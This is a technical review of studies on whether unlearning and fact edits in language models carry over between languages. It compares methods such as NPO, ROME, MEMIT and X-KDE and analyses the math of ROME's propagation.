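Farashah and colleagues concluded that forgetting stays mostly in the language used for unlearning. They too had taught the model every fact in all the languages they tested, so the choice of teaching languages can't explain the disagreement. The table compares their results for Aya-Expanse-8B with CLLPU's results for Llama-3.1-8B and Xiang and colleagues' results for Qwen and Gemma models that had learned the facts in all five languages. The rates are again this reference's calculations, averaged over all pairs of languages.

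| Model | Share of taught facts to forget | Method | Raw transfer rate | Selective transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | NPO | 96% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | Gradient difference | 90% | 46% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 1% | NPO | 13% | 12% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 1% | Gradient difference | 36% | 35% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 1% | Extended gradient difference | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | DPO | 23% | 23% |
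| Gemma2-9B | 1% | DPO | 23% | Not available |

Correcting for general damage removes much of the conflict. The gap between Llama and Aya shrinks from 54 percentage points to 11 for gradient difference, but remains large for NPO, at 43% against 12%. The extended method's selective rate is higher than its raw rate because it damaged retained facts more in the source language than in the others.

General damage explains little of the forgetting in the studies with small forget sets. Gradient difference lowered Aya's average probability of the right answer in other languages by 0.34 for the facts to forget and by 0.08 for the facts to keep. Xiang and colleagues found even less damage. After Qwen unlearned facts in English, its Turkish and German scores fell by about half for those facts but by only one point for retained facts.

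The strength of unlearning probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. The NPO results in the table come from studies that used different values of β, the setting that controls how soon the loss levels off. If *r* is the probability of the right answer divided by its probability in the reference model, the force with which NPO pushes down the logarithm of that probability is

2*r*<sup>β</sup> ÷ (1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)

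This force is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1. Farashah and colleagues set β to 1, so the force has fallen to 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundredth as likely. The CLLPU experiments used β values of 0.1 and 0.5, which leave a force of 0.77 and 0.18 at that point. NPO could therefore keep changing Llama's weights long after it had nearly stopped changing Aya's.

The results fit this explanation. After NPO, Aya still gave the right answer in English a higher probability than a model that had never learned the facts, whereas Llama's English scores fell below the equivalent level. In the Aya experiments, both versions of gradient difference suppressed the facts more strongly than NPO, and more of the forgetting carried over to other languages.

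The transfer rate can also keep rising after unlearning has finished in the source language. Both versions of gradient difference brought Aya's probability of the right answer in English to zero, so any further effect could appear only in other languages. Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting in the source language would avoid this problem. But the strength of the unlearning can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed about 90% of Qwen's score in the source language and had a transfer rate of only 23%.

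The size of the forget set is another possible explanation. It was half of the facts in CLLPU, compared with 1% in the other two studies. A larger forget set usually means more training steps and leaves fewer facts to rehearse. Lizzo and Heck report that NPO harms a model's general ability more as the forget set grows, which could explain why Llama lost so many of the facts it was meant to keep.

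Tests with smaller forget sets don't show that forgetting carries over better as the set grows. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues made a model unlearn 1%, 3% or 5% of the people it had learned about. Of the facts it could no longer recall in English, 5% survived in languages left out of the training, whatever the size of the forget set. For facts forgotten in Tamil, the share that survived rose from 13% with the smallest set to 19% with the other two. If larger sets helped forgetting spread, these shares should have fallen. However, the researchers unlearned in eight languages at once, and even their largest set, 5% of the people, was far from half.

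The choice of metric affects the raw rate less than the selective rate. In CLLPU, NPO's raw transfer rate is 96% by exact match, 96% by ROUGE-L and 92% by a measure of similar meaning, while its selective rate is 37%, 43% and 51% respectively. Farashah and colleagues used the probability of the right answer, which can fall a long way while the model still answers correctly. That measure would tend to make forgetting look more widespread, so it probably doesn't explain their low rates.

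Differences between models are harder to rule out. Qwen and Gemma had the same average transfer rate in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but Lizzo and Heck found that newer models often forgot more across languages than their predecessors. Lizzo and Heck also tested Llama 3 and Aya-23 on the same facts, but none of the studies in the table tested both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on the same facts.

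To test this directly, researchers would teach both models the same set of facts and vary the share to be forgotten from 1% to 50%, with the same number of training steps each time. They would stop each run when the model's score in the source language matched that of a model that had never learned the facts. They would then compare recall of the targeted and retained facts in every other language, judging answers by meaning.

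## Do facts edited in one language change in others?

A fact edited in one language often changes in languages with the same script, but rarely in others. Ifergan and colleagues edited facts in Mistral-7B, a model built mainly for English. After a successful edit in Spanish, the model also gave the new answer in English 66% of the time, compared with 7% after a successful edit in Hindi.

General damage to the model is a smaller problem with fact edits than with unlearning. Two other problems matter more. An edit may change little beyond the model's answers to the kind of question the editor used. It may also carry over to another language only because both languages spell a name alike, regardless of how the model stored the fact before the edit.

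### How editing methods work

Most of the experiments use ROME or MEMIT, two methods from 2022 that locate a fact and then edit it. To locate the fact, researchers run the model on a sentence such as "Alan Turing was born in the city of". They disturb the activations for Turing's name until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore them in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer is a candidate for editing. These layers usually come before the last part of the network.

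The editor then treats the layer as a lookup memory in which the activations for Turing's name are the address. It adjusts the weights so that this address leads to "Vienna" and the outputs for other addresses barely change. ROME changes one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, protects other facts more strongly.

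*Editing Across Languages*, a survey of the field by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), describes four standard measures for judging an edit.

| Measure | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give the new answer to the question used for the edit | "Where was Alan Turing born?" Vienna |
| Generality, or generalisation | Give the new answer when the question is reworded | "What is Alan Turing's birthplace?" Vienna |
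| Locality | Answer unrelated questions as before | "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" London |
| Portability | Draw conclusions from the new fact | "In which country was Alan Turing born?" Austria |

To test whether an edit carries over, researchers ask the same kinds of question in the target language. Good locality in Hindi means that an English edit left unrelated Hindi answers unchanged. An edit that had no effect in Hindi can therefore still get a perfect locality score there.

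### Early tests in English and Chinese

An early study of text-generating models found very little transfer between languages. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited models in either English or Chinese and tested them in both. GPT-4 translated the 1,037 English test cases into Chinese, and three translators corrected about 6% of the translations.

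After ROME edited facts in English, a Chinese-adapted version of Llama gave exactly the new answer to 97% of the questions used for editing, 88% of reworded English questions and only 7% of Chinese questions. Chinese was also harder to edit directly. Chinese edits succeeded on 40% of reworded Chinese questions, so English edits worked on Chinese questions about 17% as often as Chinese edits did. Chinese edits succeeded on 9% of English questions, about a tenth of the rate for English edits.

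Wang and colleagues also tested IKE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use it. After an English edit of this kind, the model gave exactly the right answer to 70% of the Chinese questions, so poor Chinese can't explain most of ROME's failures. But IKE also seriously disrupted unrelated answers, and the model kept exactly its old answer to only 7% of unrelated Chinese questions.

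ROME's edits were also narrow within English. After a ROME edit, the model never gave exactly the right answer to portability questions, even in English. These questions were hard for it anyway, since it answered only 18% correctly when IKE supplied the new fact. Still, an edit that changes Turing's birthplace but not his country of birth has replaced one association and left much of the related knowledge unchanged. When such an edit fails to reach Chinese, the cause may be this narrowness rather than a separate Chinese record.

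Scores that give partial credit make transfer look better than it was. The same English edits with ROME scored 27% in Chinese by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. But ordinary fine-tuning scored 22% while producing the exact answer only 0.1% of the time, so most of ROME's 27% was probably overlap that any answer would have had.

### Newer benchmarks

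Two years later, Durrani and colleagues still rated ROME and MEMIT as reliable within a language but poor at spreading edits to others. They rated ordinary fine-tuning the same way, along with MEND, which trains a second network to calculate edits. No method met all their requirements.

*MLaKE* (2025), a benchmark in five languages, reports that edits carry over better within a language family than between families. It concludes that models encode knowledge for different languages in distinct parameters. Poor transfer fits that conclusion, but edits could also transfer poorly because they are narrow.

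Many of these benchmarks consist of English questions translated into other languages, so they may test facts that few texts in the target language mention. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) instead wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese, with help from the model DeepSeek-R1, and then matched them with English versions. They edited four models, inserting 1,000 facts at a time.

The reported transfer with MEMIT on Llama3-8B is 59% from English to Chinese and 31% from Chinese to English. These figures are accuracy in the other language divided by accuracy in the language of the edit. Both are far too high, because the model scored well above zero even when an edit had no effect. The results for PMET, another locate-then-edit method, show this.

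| Method and language of edit | Accuracy on English questions | Accuracy on Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, English | 75.5% | 44.4% |
| MEMIT, Chinese | 19.6% | 63.2% |
| PMET, English | 19.6% | 43.2% |
| PMET, Chinese | 19.5% | 41.8% |

PMET's scores barely depend on which language the researchers edited, so its edits evidently failed. An unedited model must therefore score close to PMET's results of about 20% in English and 43% in Chinese, probably because the measure compares answers token by token and credits partial matches. Compared with PMET, MEMIT's English edits raised accuracy by 56 points in English and by about 1 point in Chinese, a transfer rate of 2%. Its Chinese edits raised accuracy by 21 points in Chinese and had no effect in English. Hu and colleagues conclude that edits stay in their own language, and these differences support that conclusion more strongly than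 the transfer scores they report.

Hu and colleagues also inserted the new facts in both languages at once. Accuracy was 63% in Chinese and 73% in English, about the same as when they edited each language alone. When they gave one model different new answers to the same question in Chinese and English, it kept them apart. This shows that the model can hold two records after editing, but not that it held two before, because the editing may have created the second.

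Edits do sometimes transfer. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) describes LangEdit, a method for making many edits in different languages one after another, and reports that some of its edits carried over to languages in which they had not been made. However, Verma and colleagues argue that an edit calculated from source-language text alone cannot produce all of the change a target language needs.

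### Editing as a measure of shared storage

Ifergan and colleagues used edits mainly to measure how much languages share, rather than to repair models. They collected about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and, by their count, seven scripts. For each kind of fact they wrote three sentences per language, which native speakers or professional translators corrected. The model was given three examples and had to complete a sentence such as "Bach was born in the city of".

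Their first quantity is consistency. If *K*<sub>a</sub> is the set of facts that a model knows in language *a*, consistency from *a* to *b* is the share of those facts that it also knows in *b*:

*C*(*a* → *b*) = |*K*<sub>a</sub> ∩ *K*<sub>b</sub>| ÷ |*K*<sub>a</sub>|

To measure sharing, they chose 500 known facts in each language and edited each one to a false but plausible answer, taken at random from another fact of the same kind. Let *E*<sub>a→b</sub> be the set of facts for which an edit made in *a* produces the new answer in *b*. Sharing is then the share of successful edits that carry over:

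*S*(*a* → *b*) = |*E*<sub>a→a</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>a→b</sub>| ÷ |*E*<sub>a→a</sub>|

The researchers averaged the results over all three wordings. An edit that works for one wording may fail for another, so sharing from a language to itself is below 100%. This same-language figure can serve as the native baseline.

The table gives results for MEMIT edits in Mistral-7B. Its last column divides sharing by the native baseline.

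| Edited in → tested in | Consistency | Sharing | Native edits in the tested language | Sharing relative to native edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → English | 71% | 66% | 57% | 116% |
| English → Spanish | 48% | 41% | 68% | 60% |
| Russian → Ukrainian | 41% | 45% | 51% | 88% |
| Russian → English | 70% | 31% | 57% | 54% |
| English → Russian | 18% | 15% | 51% | 29% |
| Hindi → English | 85% | 7% | 57% | 12% |
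| Hebrew → Arabic | 75% | 3% | 37% | 8% |
| English → Chinese | 8% | 1% | 38% | 3% |

The clearest evidence that matching answers need not come from a shared record is from Hebrew and Arabic. Of the facts Mistral got right in Hebrew, it also got 75% right in Arabic, but only 3% of successful Hebrew edits carried over to Arabic. The overlap may be high because Mistral got only 4% of the facts right in Hebrew. These were probably the easiest to learn or guess, so it would tend to get them right in Arabic too.

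The two measures can disagree, as they did for Russian. The facts Mistral knew in Russian overlapped more with those it knew in English than with those it knew in Ukrainian, but Russian edits reached Ukrainian more often than they reached English. Part of the overlap with English is due to Mistral knowing more of the facts in English (38%) than in Russian (12%). The same imbalance limits consistency from English to Russian, which could have been at most about 32% even if Mistral had known all its Russian facts in English too.

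Spanish edits tested in English may have scored 116% because the facts Mistral knew in Spanish were easier to change. The researchers edited a different set of 500 facts in each language, so the figure doesn't show that Spanish edits change English answers better than English edits do. Editing the same facts in every language would make the native baseline more exact.

Ifergan and colleagues report that Mistral's average sharing within scripts is 37.6%, the highest of the four main models they tested. This seems to be an average of three groups: about 58% for English, French, Italian and Spanish, 49% for Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and 6% for Hindi and Bengali. But Hindi and Bengali use different scripts, so their low figure is, if anything, evidence that script matters. The average across language pairs with the same script is about 55%.

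#### Agreement between editing methods

The researchers repeated their tests with ROME and with fine-tuning. The pairs of languages that shared the most edits under one method tended to share the most under the others (a correlation of 0.87), but how often edits carried over still differed a great deal between methods. Edits made to Mistral in English carried over to French 42% of the time with ROME, 40% with MEMIT and 15% with fine-tuning.

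Results for native edits, which are made and tested in the same language, explain this gap. Successful French edits worked for 69% of French wordings with ROME, 66% with MEMIT and 25% with fine-tuning. With all three methods, English edits worked on French wordings about 60% as often as French edits did. This agreement is good evidence that the result for English and French comes from the model rather than from one editing technique. The methods agree less well on Russian, where English edits worked 19% as often as native ones with ROME, 29% with MEMIT and 16% with fine-tuning.

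#### Models trained on more than one language

BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual, had the most sharing between different scripts, but the average was only 8.4%. Ifergan and colleagues note some surprising pairs, such as Italian and Hindi, where 28% of successful Italian edits carried over to Hindi but only 7% of Hindi edits carried over to Italian.

Some of these figures may rest on few facts. BLOOM's highest rate between languages with different scripts was 71%, from Japanese to Hindi, but only 15% of its Japanese edits had succeeded. The 71% is therefore based on at most about 75 of the 500 facts, and possibly fewer, because the dataset doesn't have every fact in every language. A confidence interval for each language pair would show which of these links are real.

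Training a model on two languages doesn't seem to be enough to make it share facts between them. Qwen-7B was built for both English and Chinese, but only 2% of its edits carried over in either direction. Ifergan and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew and English. Its Hebrew accuracy had risen from 4% to 18%, and 90% of Hebrew edits succeeded, but only 10% of successful Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of successful English edits to Hebrew. Weak Hebrew may explain some of the original Mistral's low sharing, but not most of what remained after the extra training.

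#### How much knowledge sharing could add

On average, the four main models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical language. If every fact were available in every language, accuracy in the best language would rise by about 54%, from 27.6% to 42.5%. Ifergan and colleagues give an increase of 53% in the text of the paper but "up to 150%" in the abstract, and they kept both figures in the version published in April 2025. The larger figure seems to be a mistake, because 42.5% is about 150% *of* 27.6%, not 150% more.

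Even a gain of 54% may be an overestimate. The researchers counted a fact as known in a language if the model got it right in any of three wordings. With 13 languages, a model had up to 39 chances at each fact, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are most likely on questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on.

### Shared facts or shared spellings

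English and French usually spell names such as "Alan Turing" the same way, so a question in either language gives the model the same tokens for the name. ROME and MEMIT use the name's activations as the key for retrieving the new fact. A French question may therefore retrieve the edited fact even if the model originally stored the French version separately. The answer can also be spelled the same across languages. "Leipzig" is the same word in English, French and Spanish, so a model that has only learned to write "Leipzig" after a certain name would pass the test in all three.

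Ifergan and colleagues' study gives mixed evidence on whether shared spelling helps edits carry over between languages. Years of birth and death transferred well, and many languages write years with the same digits. But the names of authors, film directors and discoverers transferred poorly, although languages with a common script often spell them alike. Facts with few possible answers, such as countries and musical instruments, generally transferred better. The number of possible answers may matter as much as spelling, partly because a model disturbed by the edit is more likely to give the new answer by chance when there are few alternatives.

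Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used ROME to insert six false facts in English into BLOOM-3b, a smaller version of BLOOM. They controlled for spelling by choosing names that were identical in every language tested, including Greek. For each question, they compared the model's scores for the old and new answers. The transfer rates below, for three of the facts, are the change in each language divided by the change in English.

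| False fact inserted in English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft | 107% | 99% | 18% | 11% |
| Adobe created IBM Connections | 107% | 116% | 25% | 55% |
| Sandy Bridge was a Samsung product | 129% | 153% | 56% | 64% |

Identical names were evidently not enough for full transfer. Although Hungarian uses the same script as English, the edits had much less effect there than in Spanish or Vietnamese. Identical names may have helped, since every edit had some effect in Hungarian and Greek. In the Sandy Bridge example, the effect there was more than half as large as in English.

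These results don't show that BLOOM stores facts separately for Hungarian and Greek. Neither language is in the model's official training data, so BLOOM may have understood the questions poorly. Qi and colleagues chose the two languages because the model's answers in them rarely agreed with its English ones. A stronger test would compare languages the model handles equally well.

In a larger study of unedited models, they found that shared word pieces predicted consistency between languages better than family relationships did. Across 53 languages, consistency had a correlation of about 0.7 with shared word pieces in each of three models, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for family relationships. They conclude that facts may spread mainly in a shallow way, through word pieces that languages share. In their example, BLOOM-3b was asked where David Cameron worked and answered "London" in Russian but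 "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related, but their versions of the question shared few word pieces.

Edits can also carry over between languages that write names in different letters. In Mistral, 31% of successful Russian edits reached English. *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports something similar among Indian languages. In one set of results, after an edit in Gujarati, models gave the new answer to 77% of Bengali questions but only 54% of English ones. Bengali and Gujarati are related but have different scripts.

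Edits made in Hindi complicate this pattern. In a second set of results from the same paper, they carried over to Spanish 87% of the time, about as often as to Gujarati and Bengali. Neither a shared script nor a close relationship between the languages can explain that result.

These findings suggest that shared spelling helps an edit carry over but is neither necessary nor sufficient. They don't show how much of the 55% average within scripts is due to spelling. To find out, researchers could edit facts about people whose names differ between two languages with the same script, such as Christopher Columbus, who is Cristóbal Colón in Spanish, and facts about people whose names stay the same. If the edits carried over equally often for both groups, spelling would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would have to match the groups for fame, because people whose names are translated tend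 to be the best known.

### Methods trained to spread edits

Several newer methods aim to make edits carry over between languages. Durrani and colleagues describe MPN, which adds new neurons to a model and trains them on the same fact in several languages. Another method, LU-LAFNs, looks for neurons that matter for a fact across languages, stores changes to those neurons outside the model, and applies the changes only when a user mentions the subject. An editor that trains on a fact in several languages could change several separate records at once, so its success, though useful to users, would not show that the languages shared a record before the edit.

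In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed X-KDE, a method that needs the new fact in only one language. They first fine-tuned a model on examples that pair a changed fact in one language with a question and answer in another. They included unrelated questions to teach the model when not to use the new fact. They then trained it to prefer answers in the language of the question, which corrects answers that have the right fact but are in the wrong language or format.

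The method was far better than ROME or MEMIT at spreading edits. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-2-7B after English edits.

| Method | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of one layer | 54% | 52% |
| ROME | 96% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 95% | 52% |
| IKE | 100% | 68% |
| X-KDE | 100% | 95% |

ROME's 50% in Chinese again probably reflects partial overlap between answers more than successful transfer, since light fine-tuning scored slightly higher in Chinese despite much less success in English. X-KDE also handled the consequences of an edit well, with a portability score of 77% in Chinese. In a test with 12 languages, it averaged 90%, compared with 56% for ROME. X-KDE's training data came partly from the same collection of questions as the tests, though the researchers took steps to limit the overlap.

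These results are impressive for someone who needs to correct a fact everywhere, but they are weak evidence about how the model stores facts. X-KDE keeps edits in an external memory and supplies the relevant one with the user's question, rather than writing the new fact into the model's weights. When the question is in Chinese and the edit is in English, the model has to read an English sentence and answer in Chinese. A model with completely separate English and Chinese records of Turing's birthplace could do this perfectly, because it wouldn't use either record.

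Wu and colleagues also report that without the training examples that cross languages, the score on Chinese questions falls from 95% to 77%, while the score on English questions stays at 100%. Those examples teach the model to apply a supplied fact in another language, and they need not change how it had stored any of the facts in the test. Such training can therefore raise the transfer rate by 18 points even if storage does not change.

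## Why do edits lose force between languages?

An edit made in English can fail in Hindi because the Hindi question barely triggers the change, or because it triggers a change that points in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues measured both effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with questions in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They could calculate exactly what an edit does inside the edited layer because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their changes from explicit formulas. They conclude that the wrong direction is the larger obstacle. Their measurements of the activations support this but predict the models' answers poorly.

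### The ROME update

ROME edits the weights *W* with which one layer turns a key *k* into a value *v* = *Wk*. To get the key for a name such as Alan Turing, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model on 50 short random texts that ended with the name, and averaged the activations at its last token. They then searched for a new value that makes the model answer "Vienna" when the layer outputs it, while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Alan Turing is a". The residual is the difference between this new value and the layer's current output:

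*r*<sub>1</sub> = *v*<sub>1</sub> − *Wk*<sub>1</sub>

The subscript 1 marks the source language, here English. ROME adds the following correction to *W*:

Δ*W* = *r*<sub>1</sub> (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ÷ (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>1</sub>)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so *a*<sup>T</sup>*b* is the dot product of *a* and *b*. *C* measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Its inverse, *C*<sup>−1</sup>, gives heavily used directions less weight, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

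When any key *k* reaches the edited layer, the correction adds

Δ*Wk* = *r*<sub>1</sub> × (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*) ÷ (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>1</sub>)

For the English key, the fraction is 1, so the layer outputs exactly the new value. For any other key, the layer adds the same residual, *r*<sub>1</sub>, multiplied by a different number, so the key determines how strongly the edit acts.

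MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles many facts at once:

Δ*W* = *RK*<sup>T</sup>(*C* + *KK*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

The columns of *K* and *R* are the keys and residuals of all the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the closest overall fit. When MEMIT edits five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on.

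Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a matrix *P* that removes the directions used by keys from ordinary text, so the correction leaves the layer's output for those keys almost unchanged:

Δ*W* = *RK*<sup>T</sup>*P*(*K*<sub>p</sub>*K*<sub>p</sub><sup>T</sup>*P* + *KK*<sup>T</sup>*P* + *I*)<sup>−1</sup>

*K*<sub>p</sub> holds the keys of earlier edits, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. In their derivation, Verma and colleagues simply multiply MEMIT's correction by *P*. This would weaken the edit, whereas Fang and colleagues recalculate the correction so that it still fits the new facts.

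### How an English edit misses

Let *k*<sub>2</sub> be the key for Turing's name in Hindi, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the residual that a native Hindi edit would add. After the English edit, the layer adds only α*r*<sub>1</sub> to its output for the Hindi key, where

α = (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (*k*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>1</sub>)

Verma and colleagues call α the propagation scalar. At 0, the Hindi key doesn't trigger the edit at all, and at 1 it triggers the edit as strongly as the English key does. The gap between what a native edit would add and what the English edit does add is

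*g* = *r*<sub>2</sub> − α*r*<sub>1</sub>

To separate strength from direction, they split the native residual into a multiple of the English one and a remainder perpendicular to it: *r*<sub>2</sub> = γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>⊥</sub>. Putting this into the gap and squaring the lengths gives

‖*g*‖² ÷ ‖*r*<sub>1</sub>‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖*r*<sub>⊥</sub>‖² ÷ ‖*r*<sub>1</sub>‖²

The first term is the parallel mismatch, which is zero when the edit has the right strength, α = γ. The second, the orthogonal mismatch, doesn't contain α, so changing the edit's strength can't reduce it.

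A two-dimensional example shows how the terms combine. Suppose all directions count equally in *C*, the English key is (2, 0) and the Hindi key is (0.4, 3). Then α = 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. If the English residual is (10, 0), the layer adds (2, 0) when the question is in Hindi. A native Hindi edit would have added (5, 9), so the gap is (3, 9). Dividing the squared gap, 90, by the squared length of *r*<sub>1</sub>, 100, gives 0.90, of which 0.09 comes from strength and 0.81 from direction.

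Raising α to its ideal value of 0.5 would shrink the gap only from 0.95 to 0.90 times the length of the English residual. Raising it to 0.9 would make the layer add (9, 0), which is too much, and the gap would grow to 0.98.

### Weak propagation and different residuals

In Llama, propagation from English to German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 of 32. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. At layer 20, where the researchers made their ROME edits, propagation was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and below 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu. The languages ranked in the same order in Gemma, with generally lower values.

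Verma and colleagues attribute this order to differences in grammar. English and Chinese, for example, put the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu put it after. But German is the only one of the four target languages written in Latin letters, so it shares the spelling of many names with English. Testing a distant language in Latin script, such as Vietnamese, would help separate the effects of grammar and spelling.

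Editing many facts at once causes a further problem, because a Hindi question about Turing may also trigger edits about other people. For MEMIT, the researchers divided the combined strength of these stray responses by the strength of the intended response. The ratio was between 4 and 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu. In a batch of 50 facts, each question can trigger 49 stray edits, so the ratio would be 7 (the square root of 49) if each stray response were as strong as the intended one. In Hindi and Urdu, a typical stray response was therefore stronger than the intended one.

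The orthogonal mismatch was large in every target language. At layer 20 of Llama, the orthogonal part of the native residual was 0.88 to 0.97 times as long as the English residual. If we apply the formula to the reported averages, the difference in direction accounts for about 93% of the squared gap in German and 95% to 96% in the other three languages. Even a Hindi key that triggered the edit at the ideal strength would leave most of the gap.

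A poor choice of layer doesn't explain this. For each of 82 facts, Verma and colleagues picked whichever of seven layers had the smallest orthogonal mismatch. This test is generous because it uses the native residual, which an editor working only in English wouldn't have. Even so, the average mismatch fell only to between 0.77 and 0.80, depending on the language. The best layer also varied from fact to fact. For Hindi, no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82.

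The researchers tested whether an editor could predict the residual in another language, such as Hindi, from the English one and correct the edit in advance. They tried a linear model, a small neural network and a method that averages the most similar known cases. At layer 20, the best of these explained 3.6% of the variance in German residuals and 0.8% in Urdu ones. At layer 28, the figure for German was 8.4%. The researchers also proved that a correction based only on the source residual must leave behind whatever variance that residual can't predict. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the keys, the wording of the question or the identity of the language.

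The residuals for different languages are more closely related than these results suggest. The averages for Llama imply a cosine similarity of about 0.46 between English and German residuals and 0.22 between English and Urdu ones. Two random directions in the residuals' 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

However, the overlap may not be specific to each fact. At a similarity of 0.46, a scaled copy of the English residual accounts for about 21% of the German residual's squared length, but the predictors explained only 3.6% of the variance. Variance excludes whatever all German residuals share, so much of the overlap could be a component that appears in every edit. The predictors may instead have missed part of the relationship, since they compressed each residual to at most 100 numbers. Comparing German residuals with English residuals for different facts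 would show how much of the overlap is generic.

### Nearly perpendicular weight changes

Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes that MEMIT made to Llama3-8B for Chinese and English edits, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.027 to 0.042. They suggest that the model stores knowledge for the two languages in separate subspaces. Verma and colleagues set out to explain this low similarity.

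The formula shows why such a low figure is weak evidence for this. For a single fact, the similarity between two weight changes is the similarity between the residuals multiplied by the similarity between the parts that come from the keys. Similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, would give 0.03, so the weight changes can look almost unrelated even when the residuals and the key parts both partly overlap.

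Hu and colleagues also edited in both languages at once and found that the change was nearly the sum of the two separate changes, with a similarity above 0.976. They interpret this as further evidence of independence, but MEMIT's formula makes the result likely even without independence. *RK*<sup>T</sup> is already a sum over facts, and the only other term that involves the new keys, *KK*<sup>T</sup>, is usually small compared with *C*. Two batches of English edits might add up just as closely.

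### Aligning languages before editing

If weak propagation were the main problem, making the keys more alike should help edits carry over between languages. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 of each model to produce similar activations at the end of a name when the same fact appeared in different languages, and dissimilar activations for different facts. They also trained on Wikipedia text to preserve the models' general language ability. They then repeated the English edits on a separate set of facts.

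The table shows ROME's results in Llama before and after this training. Efficacy is the share of facts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The total gap comes from applying the formula above to the reported averages, so it is approximate.

| Language of question | Propagation (α) | Ideal propagation (γ) | Orthogonal mismatch | Total gap | Efficacy |
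|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.470 → 0.486 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.231 → 0.261 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.197 → 0.223 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.297 → 0.302 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

Propagation rose sharply in all four languages, while the orthogonal mismatch barely changed. Verma and colleagues conclude that aligning the keys is necessary for transfer but not sufficient. The results show that better propagation doesn't guarantee success, but they fit the rest of the explanation badly. Propagation overshot its ideal value in every language, and the total gap grew in three of them. Yet efficacy rose in those three, by 12.5 points in Urdu, and fell by 11 points in German, where the gap shrank slightly.

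Even the German decline is ambiguous. The researchers also measured how far each edit shifted the log of the ratio between the new answer's probability and the old one's. For German questions, the average shift rose from 0.38 to 1.18 after alignment, so the edits became stronger by this measure. A few very large shifts could have raised the average while fewer facts crossed the threshold for efficacy. Or the old German answers may have had a larger lead in probability before the edit in the aligned model, so that edits needed a larger shift to cross the threshold.

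The training changed more than the keys. ROME's efficacy in English rose from 51% to 64%. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every language. In Urdu it fell from 45% to 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In Gemma, alignment reduced ROME's efficacy in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer, although it helped MEMIT in many cases.

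### Does the gap predict the model's answers?

Across individual edits in Llama, a larger gap was weakly correlated with worse transfer. Verma and colleagues measured transfer with a penalty, defined as how much more a native edit raises the log-probability of the new answer than an English edit does. The correlations between the gap and this penalty ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the language and the type of correlation. The highest corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

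Their derivation suggests why. To a first approximation, only the part of the gap that lies along one direction affects the probability of the answer. A small gap therefore guarantees a small penalty, but a large gap can be harmless if most of it lies in other directions. The native residual is also just the solution that the search happened to find. Other residuals may produce the same answer, but their distance from the native residual would still count as error.

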